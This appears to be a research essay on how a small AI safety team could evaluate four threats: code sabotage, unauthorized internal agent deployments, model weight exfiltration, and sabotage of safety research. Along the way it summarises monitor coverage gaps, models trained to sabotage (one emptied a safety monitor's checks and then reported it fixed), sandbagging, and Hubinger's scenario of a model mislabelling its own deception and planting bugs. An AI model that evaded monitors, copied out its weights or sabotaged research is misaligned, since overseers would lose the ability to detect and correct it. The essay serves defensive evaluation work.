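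Outside evaluators' access has improved. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If other companies grant similar access, outsiders may be able to do the larger evaluation, and a small internal team may be more useful running checks that someone has to repeat every week.

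### Why a realistic copy is hard to build

In a full control evaluation, the team would instruct an agent to start an unrecorded copy of itself in a closed environment, then measure how often the agent succeeds, how long the copy lasts, and how much the copy can access. For the result to apply to the company, the environment has to resemble the company's systems for assigning chips to jobs, granting permissions, running models and monitoring agents. In a large company, several teams probably manage these systems, and each would have to explain its part.

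The environment also has to allow for different forms of the threat, two of which Anthropic describes. The copy might have its own chips, or it might be a program that sends requests to the company's existing model servers with special privileges. Shlegeris suggests that the size of the problem depends on whether agents need direct access to model weights for their work, which a team can find out before it builds anything. If the company's agents have no such access, the team can leave out the form that needs its own chips, but it still has to test misuse of the model servers.

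Computing power is valuable, so many Anthropic employees might notice and investigate unexplained use of chips. Anthropic counts on this protection but rates it as weak. A closed copy with a few machines can't test it, because no employees are competing to use those machines.

A pilot at OpenAI gives some idea of the effort required. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.

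A small team can spare two people for about three weeks. But OpenAI's support made the pilot possible, and this team has little such support from its own employer. Its members may already be able to read much of the code, but they can't require a busy infrastructure engineer to spend an afternoon explaining it. They could build a simplified environment without that help, but if an agent escaped the monitor there, an engineer could fairly reply that the real system works differently.

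### An inventory of running agents

The team can begin with the simpler question of whether the company has a record and an owner for every agent now running on its computers. An owner is a named person who can say what the agent is for and has the authority to stop it.

The register in the code sabotage example listed agents as they started. An inventory checks a register like that against other evidence, because an agent that never reached the register won't appear in it. The team could do this for one group of machines on one day:

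1. It collects the company's records of which programs are using chips and which programs are sending requests to the model servers. It needs both, because the two forms that Anthropic describes leave different traces.
2. It picks out the programs that are AI agents and looks for each one in the register.
3. It asks the listed owner to confirm that the agent is theirs and is still doing the work they gave it.
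4. It checks whether the monitor has received that agent's recent actions.
5. For any agent that fails a check, it notes how much computing power the agent is using and what it has permission to change.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Finding | Agents | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, monitored, and the owner confirms it | 352 | Authorized |
| Recorded and monitored, but nobody confirms ownership | 21 | Nobody would notice if its work changed |
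| Recorded and owned, but unmonitored | 18 | Rogue by Shlegeris's definition, though a person knows about it |
| No record | 9 | A forgotten experiment, a gap in the register or an unauthorized deployment |

Most of the 48 agents that fail a check would probably have innocent explanations. Someone may have left the company, or started a test on Friday and forgotten about it. The finding is still useful because an unauthorized agent would be hard to pick out among dozens of forgotten ones. Managers can also understand it without accepting any theory about scheming AI, and they have a financial reason to care about chips that nobody admits to using.

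The problem has already occurred. Mowshowitz lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics of Anthropic's August risk report. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that evaluators in the OpenAI pilot estimated that the system was set up to monitor only about 75% to 94% of what OpenAI's internal agents did, counting agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong.

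Much of the other 6% to 25% could be approved work that the monitoring system didn't yet cover, so it isn't evidence of unauthorized agents. An inventory would help to distinguish the two. Such a wide range also suggests that even people with deep access may struggle to produce an exact figure, so a small team should start with one group of machines instead of the whole company.

The work fits the constraints on Shlegeris's ten people fairly well. The team reads existing records after the fact, so it doesn't delay anyone's job, and most colleagues only have to answer a short message. The team needs permission to read the records and someone in infrastructure to explain what they contain, but a working copy of the same systems would require much more help.

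### From an inventory to a control evaluation

An inventory finds agents that people forgot to register, but it isn't designed, as a control evaluation is, for an AI that is trying to defeat the safeguards. An agent trying to stay hidden might disguise itself as an ordinary program or alter the records that the team relies on. If the inventory finds no unexplained agents, the company's record-keeping is good, but the team has learned little about how well its safeguards would work against such an agent.

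The team can close part of this gap by planting test programs. With the security team's approval, it starts some harmless programs that behave like agents but don't appear in the register, then asks colleagues who don't know about them to carry out the inventory. The share of planted programs they fail to find is a miss rate, but not the miss rate against a capable model, because the team chose how to hide the programs. To measure that, the team would have to let a model do the hiding in a closed environment, which would again require a realistic copy.

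Planted tests would also show how much the company gains by repeating the inventory. Suppose the monitor misses 90% of attempts to start an unauthorized deployment, and a daily inventory has a 20% chance of finding one that is already running. The chance that a deployment is still undetected after ten inventories is

$$0.9 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10%, compared with 90% if the company relies on the monitor alone. The calculation assumes that each inventory is an independent chance to find the deployment. If the agent is hidden in a place that the inventory never examines, repeating it doesn't help. A deployment that lasts an hour would usually be over before the next inventory, and Shlegeris thinks an hour could be enough for an agent to find a more durable foothold. Daily checks therefore work best against the persistent deployments that Anthropic has in mind.

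Finding an agent doesn't stop it, either. METR concluded that agents couldn't keep a deployment running, but it assumed that the company would make shutting the deployment down a high priority. For each planted program that colleagues find, the team can record how long those colleagues take to reach someone with the authority to shut it down, and whether that person does so before learning that it is a test.

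## The case for starting with a model copying out its own weights

Weight exfiltration is the least reversible of the four threats because the company can't shut down the machines running a model once its weights reach a server it doesn't control. If agents start an unauthorized deployment inside the company, it still can. Exfiltration is also the easiest threat to score, and AI companies already employ people to prevent theft of their models. But an escaped copy would have far fewer resources than one inside the company, and the security team may be better placed to run the test.

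### Why the company can't recall a copy

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers and does a long series of calculations on them using the weights. Anyone with the weights file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Anthropic's largest models take up several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

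A company can't cancel a copied weights file the way it can cancel a stolen password. The copy works without any connection to the company, and whoever holds it can make more. The company's monitors run on its own servers, so they don't cover the copy.

An escaped model would still need chips, a way to pay for them, and software that lets it work as an agent. In the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) expected such a model to have trouble dealing with a compute provider or a source of funds without arousing suspicion. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes.

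Later models have shown some of the skills that Opus 4 lacked. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent registered accounts with an online service and used a second account to approve its own work. An escaped model would need to open accounts in much the same way, although paying for servers every month would be much harder.

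### How Anthropic's assessment changed

Anthropic calls this pathway "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation". A model copies its own weights, or another model's, to an outside server, sets up software to run them there, and buys or steals more computing power. Self-exfiltration takes only a few actions, most of them highly suspicious, while autonomous operation takes sustained work on difficult tasks. In its April 2026 update, Anthropic added that an escaped copy would be dangerous even if it couldn't support itself, because criminals could steal the weights from a less secure server.

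The table compares Anthropic's ratings of the factors that limit the risk. Some of the categories changed slightly between the two reports.

| Factor | 2025 pilot (Claude Opus 4) | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| The company would detect an attempt | Strong | Weak |
| Security protects the weights | Moderate | Weak |
| An escaped model could do only limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |
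| The model is too unreliable to support itself | Moderate | Not rated separately |

The rating for detection fell in two steps, with moderate as the middle rating in the February 2026 report. In the pilot, Anthropic thought Opus 4 would almost have to reveal its plan in its written reasoning and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. It also thought an attempt would probably happen in a tool where an employee could watch. By April, Anthropic was using a model that was much better at getting around restrictions, and some of that use was in settings that people seldom checked. It also wrote that reviewing records afterward is unsuitable for irreversible harms.

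The evidence that a model wouldn't try to copy out its weights is mixed. In the pilot tests, Opus 4 never attempted this on its own initiative, even in honeypots that made success look very likely. It tried only after a tester had led it, over many turns, to believe that escape was the ethical choice. But when Anthropic placed the model in a scenario where it was already running on an outside server with a modified system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work), it was very likely to act on its own to pursue the goals in that prompt, and it seemed unlikely to delete itself or report what had happened. A single session that persuaded a model to escape could therefore start a lasting problem.

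Anthropic's claim that the harm would be limited is also weaker than its unchanged rating suggests. Both reports argue that catching a model trying to copy out its weights might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add, presumably because the company would learn that its model was dangerous. This benefit depends on detection, which Anthropic now rates as weak.

Mowshowitz rejects the August version of the argument, in which Anthropic expects to catch an exfiltration and limit the damage. He sees no reason to assume the escape of Anthropic's strongest internal model would be anything other than "quite bad". He also points out that in one set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Those evaluations didn't run on systems built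 to protect weights, so they are weak evidence about the chance of theft, but they count against the assumption that someone would notice.

### Reasons to test it first

To score this test, a team only has to check whether the dummy file that stands in for the weights reached the outside machine whole. The team doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions or the quality of any work, so the result is harder to dispute than a finding that an agent spoiled an experiment. Because the file is a dummy, no real weights are at risk.

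The team should also measure how often the company notices a failed attempt. Let $s$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and $d$ the chance that the company notices a failed attempt and stops the model from trying again. If the model keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it, the chance that the weights eventually get out is

$$P = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)d}$$

Suppose a model keeps trying to copy out its weights until it succeeds or the company notices a failed attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the weights get out 36% of the time when the company notices one failure in five, and 12% of the time when it notices four in five. Noticing every failure only lowers the figure to 10%, because the first attempt may succeed. Better review of past records can't reduce it below that, so the company has to block more attempts. With code sabotage, by contrast, finding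 the fault a week later is often good enough.

Anthropic calls any given attempt by a model to copy out its own weights "somewhat unlikely to succeed" and thinks its monitoring would probably detect a failed attempt. But in the pilot it admitted that it had not directly evaluated whether an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could get the weights out. In April it had still not tested the barriers around its most autonomous agents against this or any other pathway, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of those barriers. A dummy-file test would replace some of these guesses with measurements.

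The team would also have allies in the security staff, who already worry about criminals and spies taking the weights. These staff don't need to believe that a model might scheme against the company to support the test. They can explain the network, permit the test and fix the weaknesses it finds. For a team with little backing, this help may matter more than the clean score.

### What conventional security covers

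RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed public study of weight theft. It describes 38 ways to attack a company's weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. The lowest level stops amateurs, the middle one stops organised criminals and many insiders, and the highest stops the top-priority operations of the most capable governments. Its recommendations include keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them, and running a programme against insider threats.

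Anthropic's protections, designed to stop most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, fall near the middle of this scale. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or governments with new attack methods. It listed ten main controls but redacted caveats on six of them.

Some of these controls should work about as well against an agent as against a person. Limits on how fast data can leave are the best example. If the weights take up two terabytes, sending them out takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but more than two days at ten megabytes a second. A strict limit gives staff time to stop the transfer before it finishes. Requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights should also help, if that employee checks what the agent would use them for.

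Anthropic also requires physical security keys, approved devices and connections from approved locations, mainly to keep out someone with a stolen password. An agent that an engineer has started on an approved machine may already have passed all three checks. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An agent working with such a person's permissions would have much the same access, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its security programme stops insiders of that kind. Mythos Preview occasionally receives fairly sensitive access, though not permission to manage access controls.

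### Less computing power and no inside access

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks weight exfiltration below unauthorized internal deployments because an escaped copy would have far fewer resources. He is comparing it with a severe internal deployment:

| | Severe deployment inside the company | Escaped copy outside |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A large share of the company's, such as 25% | What the model can buy, earn or steal |
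| Access to the company's work | Can alter programs, experiments and safety methods | No privileged access |
| How the company can end it | By shutting down its own machines | Only with help from whoever runs the outside servers, if it can find them |

If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, a quarter of a company's 100,000 GPUs would cost roughly $438 million a year. An escaped model that earned $1 million a year and spent it all on computing could rent about 57 GPUs. Other organisations with similar models and far more chips would soon get ahead of it, as Greenblatt expects. The escaped model also couldn't tamper with the training of the company's next model, as an internal deployment might.

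Greenblatt thinks an escaped copy could be deadly if attacking turns out to be much easier than defending, or if the world spends too little on defence. The copy could also get the chips it would otherwise lack by allying with a government that has plenty of computing power but couldn't steal the model on its own.

His ranking is most convincing if severe internal deployments are feasible, which he himself doubts. The comparison is much closer for the small deployments that METR found plausible. An agent using ten GPUs inside the company may have less computing power than an escaped copy with a modest income. The internal agent still has inside access, but the company can shut it down within minutes of finding it. A developer whose agents can't yet take over much of its datacenter therefore has less reason to put exfiltration second.

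### When exfiltration matters more or less

Greenblatt might move this threat up to second place for a developer willing to pause development for years, because an escaped copy could keep improving or help someone else catch up, which might force the developer to abandon the pause. An escape matters less if the developer never meant to pause, since the company and its rivals would have kept developing anyway. Greenblatt also suspects that a developer with very little will to act would find exfiltration harder to prevent than sabotage of useful work. The ten people in Shlegeris's essay work for a developer of this kind.

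The threat matters less if comparable weights are already public or many groups have stolen them, because people could then run the same kind of model without any escape. Greenblatt would still prefer that people control the model, but he thinks an escaped copy might not be able to run many instances of itself if others were already competing for the same money and chips.

Whether that is true today depends on the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states, only as an opinion, that the publicly available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. A team can compare its employer's best internal model with the best public one on the skills an escaped model would need, such as running unattended for days. If the gap is small, the team has a good reason to start with another threat.

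### What a small team would add

In an ordinary security test, specialists try to break in or misuse an employee's account. They may never consider an agent that already has permission to use the system. The same blog post describes a case at Anthropic where an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Nobody had broken in, so a test of the outer defences wouldn't have revealed the problem.

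The small team can also test the monitors that read agents' actions and reasoning, which have no equivalent for human thieves. The first thing to check is how much of the agents' activity the monitors read. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's monitors read all the reasoning from its common agent tools but sampled only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. If an attempt took ten steps in that traffic and the monitors sampled each step independently, they would have only about a 2% chance of reading at least one.

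Before building anything, the team should ask which agents can reach a system that holds real weights, or could get approval to do so. If none can, the team should leave this threat to the security team and ask to be told when permissions change. If some can, the best first step is a joint test with the security team, which places a dummy file behind the same protections as the real weights. The small team supplies the agent, an ordinary task and a way to score the monitor. They record whether the whole file got out, which alarm sounded first, and whether that alarm reached someone who could cut the connection in time.

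After that, the security team should own the test. It controls the network limits and access approvals, so it would have to make most of the repairs anyway, and it can repeat the test whenever those controls change. A small team should keep the whole job only if the security team refuses to treat agents as possible thieves, and only until it has shown that an agent can get the dummy file out. Otherwise, the small team need only rerun the monitor's part of the test when the company adopts a new model, since a new model may reveal less of its plan in its reasoning.

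## The case for starting with sabotage of safety research

A small safety team needs less permission to test for sabotage of safety research than for any other threat, because it does this kind of research itself. Sabotage could also have far-reaching effects, since a company relies on safety research to decide which models to trust and which safeguards to build. But research often fails for innocent reasons, so a team that finds a bad experiment may not be able to tell whether the agent spoiled it on purpose.

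### Low effort, reversed results and hidden abilities

People often use "sabotage of safety research" to refer to three different threats. In one, an agent may put too little effort into many research tasks, for example by withholding its best ideas or stopping at the first approach that partly works. The low effort doesn't do much harm on any single task, but the company's safety research falls behind.

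An agent may instead reverse one important result. Suppose a company asks it to compare two monitors and plans to install the better one. The agent could make the worse monitor look better by leaving the hardest cases out of the comparison.

A model can also deceive researchers who are studying it. Companies and governments test whether new models have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that deliberately does badly on these tests may look safe to release. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that such underperformance could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

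| | Low effort | Reversed result | Hidden ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's role | Researcher | Researcher | Subject of the test |
| Bad actions needed | Many | Few | Enough wrong answers to lower the score |
| What people can check the work against | Usually nothing exact | The true result, if someone knows it | The test's answer key |

The project behind *Sandbagging*, a series of LessWrong posts, had to choose between research sabotage and hidden abilities when designing its test settings. It first leaned towards research sabotage because that seemed more concrete, though much of the work turned out to apply to both. In either case, a model has to underperform without getting caught and resist attempts to bring out its full ability.

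The main difference the series finds is that a capability test's score measures what the testers care about, while nobody has an equally good measure of how much a piece of research contributes. An agent could therefore score well on whatever measure the company picks and still contribute little.

A team can therefore use the same mathematics or coding tasks to study either threat, as long as it changes what the defenders see. They should get the true scores when the team is studying hidden abilities, but only a substitute, such as a reviewer's opinion of the work, when it is studying research sabotage. Giving them the true scores in both cases makes research sabotage look easier to catch than it is.

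The series groups low effort and planted bugs as research sabotage. A small team has reason to separate them because low effort is a diffuse threat, whereas a reversed result is concentrated, so the team can score it in a single experiment.

### Hubinger's scenario

In 2024, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in a personal capacity for taking this threat seriously. He expects most of the direct danger of an AI takeover to come from models more capable than people. But he thinks the decisive mistake may happen earlier, when models of roughly human ability start doing most AI safety research. If those models sabotage the research, people may train much more powerful models using safety methods that don't work.

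His scenario goes roughly like this:

1. A company trains a model that can run machine learning experiments by itself, and uses it heavily for safety research. People approve each action it proposes, but the company takes no other precautions against sabotage.
2. Training has given the model a goal that the company didn't intend. The model realises that some of its experiments are meant to detect such goals, and it wants later models to keep the goal.
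3. In one set of experiments, the model labels patterns of activity inside an AI system according to what they represent. When it comes across a pattern linked to its own deception, it gives the pattern an innocent label. The company repeats the labelling and asks the model to check its own work, but the model repeats the false label and approves it.
4. The model writes honeypot tests that it will recognise if the company later uses them on it.
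5. It adds bugs that make experiments look more successful than they were. The company finds some of them and puts them down to ordinary mistakes. The model also writes harmless code that looks suspicious, so that reviewers get used to false alarms.

To sabotage safety research, a model needs research skill, but it also has to make a plan, understand its own situation and judge what would arouse suspicion. Separate copies have to follow the same plan, perhaps without communicating. If they can't, one copy will label a pattern "deception" and another will label it something harmless, and the disagreement gives the company a reason to investigate.

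In Hubinger's other scenario, a model uses the same skills inside the United States government. It persuades employees to share secrets with it, then passes the secrets to a copy of itself with internet access, which leaks them to China. A small team inside an AI company could not realistically test this.

The evaluation Hubinger proposes is also too big for a small team. It is a war game in which one copy of a model devises a strategy and writes instructions for other copies. Those copies run experiments and advise managers in a simulated company, and an umpire decides whether they get a dangerous model deployed. Hubinger doesn't expect anyone to be able to build the full version soon. A team could still test one step of his scenario, such as inserting a bug that changes an experiment's conclusion.

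### Why Greenblatt puts checkable research high

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt worries about sabotage of safety research because it interferes with the work meant to reduce every other risk. If an agent spoils a study of monitors, the company may install a weak monitor that also misses code sabotage and unauthorized deployments.

So he ranks easily checked safety research above other useful work. He ranks security work slightly lower because he thinks extra labour would help it less. He would also like unsabotaged help with harder conceptual questions, but he doesn't think his plan to hand over to trustworthy successors strictly requires it.

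If people can easily check a piece of research, ordinary checking may already be enough to catch sabotage. The case for an evaluation therefore depends on whether people do check, and on whether a result that looks easy to check is still easy to check when someone has tried to make it misleading.

### Shlegeris's objection to strict limits

Hubinger also drafted rules for a company whose model is capable of this kind of sabotage. Staff could study the model, but they couldn't use it for their daily work or let it write code or run experiments autonomously. The company could lift these limits once it had made a strong argument that a particular use was safe.

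Shlegeris replied that the limits were "wildly unaffordable". He thought it extremely unlikely that a sensible company should agree to give up its best model as a coding agent, and suggested treating the model much as companies treat outside contractors. Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger would let the company lift the limits, and Shlegeris seems to have accepted the correction. The same commenter found the contractor comparison too weak and proposed imagining contractors with a 25% chance of all being foreign spies.

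The two sides disagree less than the word "unaffordable" suggests. A company can keep using the model if it has good evidence that its safeguards work, and a control evaluation is one way to get it. But managers who won't accept a slower coding tool would also reject a ban on the best one, so a team with little backing should test a safeguard that slows work only slightly, such as a second review of important experiments.

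Shlegeris also proposed a standard for such safeguards. Before a model manages a dangerous amount of sabotage, the company should get evidence that favours deliberate sabotage by about 20 to 1, meaning that the evidence is twenty times as likely if the model is a saboteur as if it isn't. What the company should then believe depends on where it started:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times 20$$

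Managers who began with a 1% suspicion should now put the chance at about 17%, and those who began at 5% should put it at about 51%. Either figure would justify an investigation, though neither is proof.

### Work the team already owns

A small team needs help from other departments to test for weight exfiltration or unauthorized deployments. But a safety team that studies monitors already has its own research questions, code, records and agents. It can copy a finished experiment into a closed environment within a week, and its members know which parts are easy to get wrong.

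The team can also act on what it finds. If its reviewers miss a reversed result, the team can require a second person to rerun the decisive step in its own projects, starting the next day. To act on a finding about the login service, it would have to wait for whoever runs that service.

This freedom covers only the team's own work. Other safety groups may run the experiments that matter most to the company, and the team would need their agreement to copy those. The team may also document its experiments better than other groups do, which would make its reviewers' job easier than that of reviewers elsewhere.

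### Anthropic's audit of models trained to sabotage

Anthropic has tested whether it could recognise a saboteur model before deploying it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work in general, including its research. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code, instructed it to do damage, and trained new models on its responses with the instructions removed. They also trained one of the saboteurs on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave badly. For comparison, they included two models with no sabotage training.

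An automated auditing agent ran all five models through simulated tasks and produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A human researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company, and each of the other two less than 50%.

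The evidence was sometimes blatant. A user asked one saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor was supposed to look for, then said the monitor was working again. In another transcript, a model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

Without the human researcher, the audit would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. The automated agent flagged nearly all the incriminating transcripts individually, but in its summaries and average scores they didn't stand out from other odd behaviour, which the two harmless models also showed. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. He still missed some evidence, including a prompt that led one model to state its plan outright.

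When a small team looks for a reversed result, someone should read the most suspicious individual runs instead of relying on an average. To detect low effort, the team should look at the average across runs, because each run may look acceptable on its own and the problem may be visible only in the average. Treutlein and colleagues write that they have not seen their automated auditors investigate such averages effectively.

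The study is only limited evidence that an audit would catch a careful saboteur. The researchers didn't train the models to hide their intentions, and the saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to find. A model that recognised the audit might have behaved well until the company deployed it. Auditors also judge a model as a whole, while someone reading a finished experiment has to decide whether to believe that one result.

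### How well auditors judge finished research

The best evidence on judging finished research is much less encouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert human researcher stand in for a capable, misaligned AI. The researcher answered ten new safety questions honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions meant to change the main conclusion. The researcher could interfere at any stage, from the choice of experiment to the final report.

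Twenty-five human auditors made 104 audits, spending 90 minutes on each. They could read the whole record of the work, use AI assistants and run their own experiments. Their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged work and 40% for honest work. When an audit of sabotaged work was paired at random with an audit of honest work, the sabotaged work had the higher estimate about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference from guessing was not statistically significant.

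The auditors had even more trouble saying what was wrong. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of their chances and missed it altogether in 74%. No auditor found any part of 16 of the 33 flaws. Some of the best AI models appeared to do better, even though they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified about 32%, but the advantage over people is uncertain because there were only ten research questions.

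These figures allow a comparison with Shlegeris's standard. When auditors counted an estimate of 54% or more as a flag, they flagged 51% of the audits of sabotaged work and 31% of the audits of honest work. One flag therefore favours sabotage by only 51 to 31, or about 1.6 to 1. It would take about six flags in a row, on six unrelated pieces of research by the same model, to reach 20 to 1:

$$\left(\frac{0.51}{0.31}\right)^{6} \approx 20$$

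A company that looks at experiments one at a time would probably never connect those six flags. Detection is even harder when sabotage is rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of research were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of audits flagged at a 50% threshold would involve sabotage.

The study may overstate the problem because the saboteur already knew the honest result and so knew which way to shift it. An agent working on an open question would have to find out or guess. One person also produced all the sabotage, and other saboteurs might leave clearer traces. Still, the auditors had much more time and access than most colleagues who read a research report.

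### When honest agents fail

The auditors' difficulty would matter less if honest agents did consistently good research, because a bad result would then be suspicious in itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents do research, using the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

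The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done the engineering almost entirely by themselves and had started with ideas much like those of the original authors. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and both wrote papers built around negative findings. One paper concluded that a whole class of methods couldn't work because a few attempts had failed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

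A suspicious reader could take much of this for sabotage. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They ignored instructions about how long to explore, and they responded to repeated criticism from AI reviewers mostly by adding caveats. Shenoy and colleagues told the auditors in their study that sabotage could include deliberately poor experiments and a failure to try better approaches. One of the flaws they planted was training a model on half as many examples.

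Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent evidence to make a paper look better. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims and report disappointing ones. Subagents, which handled parts of the work for the main agents, invented or misstated results five times, but the main agents caught each case. Even with full logs, some collaborators on the study thought that settling on a negative result so early resembled cheating.

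Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, which would make deliberate failures easier to spot. For now, a team that gives an agent an open question and gets a poor paper learns almost nothing about the agent's intentions.

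Tests of whether models sabotage research on their own initiative have the same problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but people checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. *Gram* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs, and attributes many of those cases to overeagerness.

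UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round with 297 scenarios, in which again no model started sabotaging research on its own. When testers put models into tasks where sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. Kirk, Souly and colleagues report in the paper of the same title that all the models sometimes left tasks only partly done. That might mean low effort or a lack of ability, and the resulting work may not show which.

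A team can leave the question of intent until later, as with faulty code. *Sandbagging* likewise separates detecting poor performance from finding evidence that it was deliberate, because the two call for different responses.

### One experiment with a known answer

A team can avoid most of this difficulty by testing an agent on a single experiment whose result the team already knows. For example, it might compare two monitors on the same 200 recorded agent sessions, repeating the comparison until it is sure that monitor A catches more attacks than monitor B. It then asks a fresh agent to make the same comparison and recommend a monitor. If the agent recommends monitor B, the recommendation is wrong, whatever the agent's reasons.

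The experiment should be unpublished, so that neither the agents nor the reviewers can look up the answer. An honest agent should also normally be able to complete it. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were good at the engineering, and report that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. Running a well-specified comparison is much closer to that kind of work than to inventing a new method.

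The team runs the experiment many times. In half the runs, the team gives the agent only the ordinary request. In the other half, it also instructs the agent to reverse the conclusion without attracting attention. Reviewers who know neither the right answer nor the agent's instructions then read each report and its records, and say whether they would trust the result.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the team does twenty honest runs and twenty sabotaged ones. Three honest agents recommend the wrong monitor, and reviewers accept two of those reports. Twelve saboteurs get the wrong monitor recommended, and reviewers accept seven of those reports. A wrong recommendation then gets through in 10% of honest runs and 35% of sabotaged ones. Without the honest runs, the team couldn't tell how much of the 35% was due to sabotage and how much to a difficult task or careless review.

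The team can use the same runs to test whether a simple safeguard helps, such as having a second reviewer read each report independently or having another agent repeat the decisive calculation from the original data. Shenoy and colleagues found that combining the best findings of two human audits raised the identification score, which gives half credit for partial answers, from 22% to 34%. The higher score assumes someone can pick out the correct findings from the two audits, so a team should measure what its reviewers decide together, not just what either noticed.

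This narrow test covers only reversed results. An agent can recommend the right monitor and still withhold an idea for a much better one, so the test can't detect low effort. It also doesn't show whether a model would hide a dangerous ability, and it leaves out the coordination between copies that Hubinger's scenario requires. Finally, it gives the saboteur a simple target. In open-ended research, an agent may not know what the honest answer would be, and nobody else has an answer to compare with the report.

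A bad score would therefore be stronger evidence than a good one. If reviewers accept reversed results in a short, well-documented comparison, they are unlikely to catch them in months of open-ended work. If they catch nearly all of them, the team has evidence only about its reviews of this kind of comparison, and would need a harder experiment before relying on those reviews for less clear-cut work.

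## What a small team can measure with few trials and few hours

A small team can usually afford a hundred test runs, because agents are cheap to run. A hundred runs are enough to estimate how often a monitor misses a clear-cut harmful act, such as exfiltrating a dummy file, but far too few to detect a slight drop in the quality of an agent's work. Most of the expense is people's time, and testing each of the four threats takes very different amounts of it.

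### Five costs

The table compares one possible first test for each threat: faults planted in the register of agents, a hidden agent in a copy of the company's infrastructure, a dummy weights file, and a safety experiment whose answer the team already knows. A "week" means one person working full-time for a week.

| Threat | Building the environment | Realistic tasks | 100 agent runs | Grading 100 outcomes | Help from other teams |
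|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sabotage | 1–2 weeks | Past code changes, perhaps a few dozen | $60–$5,700 | Under a week, mostly by script | Little |
| Unauthorized deployment | 8 weeks or more | Infrastructure staff must help write them | $60–$5,700, plus chips | About a week | A great deal |
| Weight exfiltration | 2–4 weeks | Ordinary jobs on systems near the weights | $60–$5,700 | Under a day, by script | A lot, from the security team |
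| Sabotage of safety research | 1 week | The team's own experiments, a few at a time | $60–$5,700, plus chips | 1–4 weeks of reading | Little |

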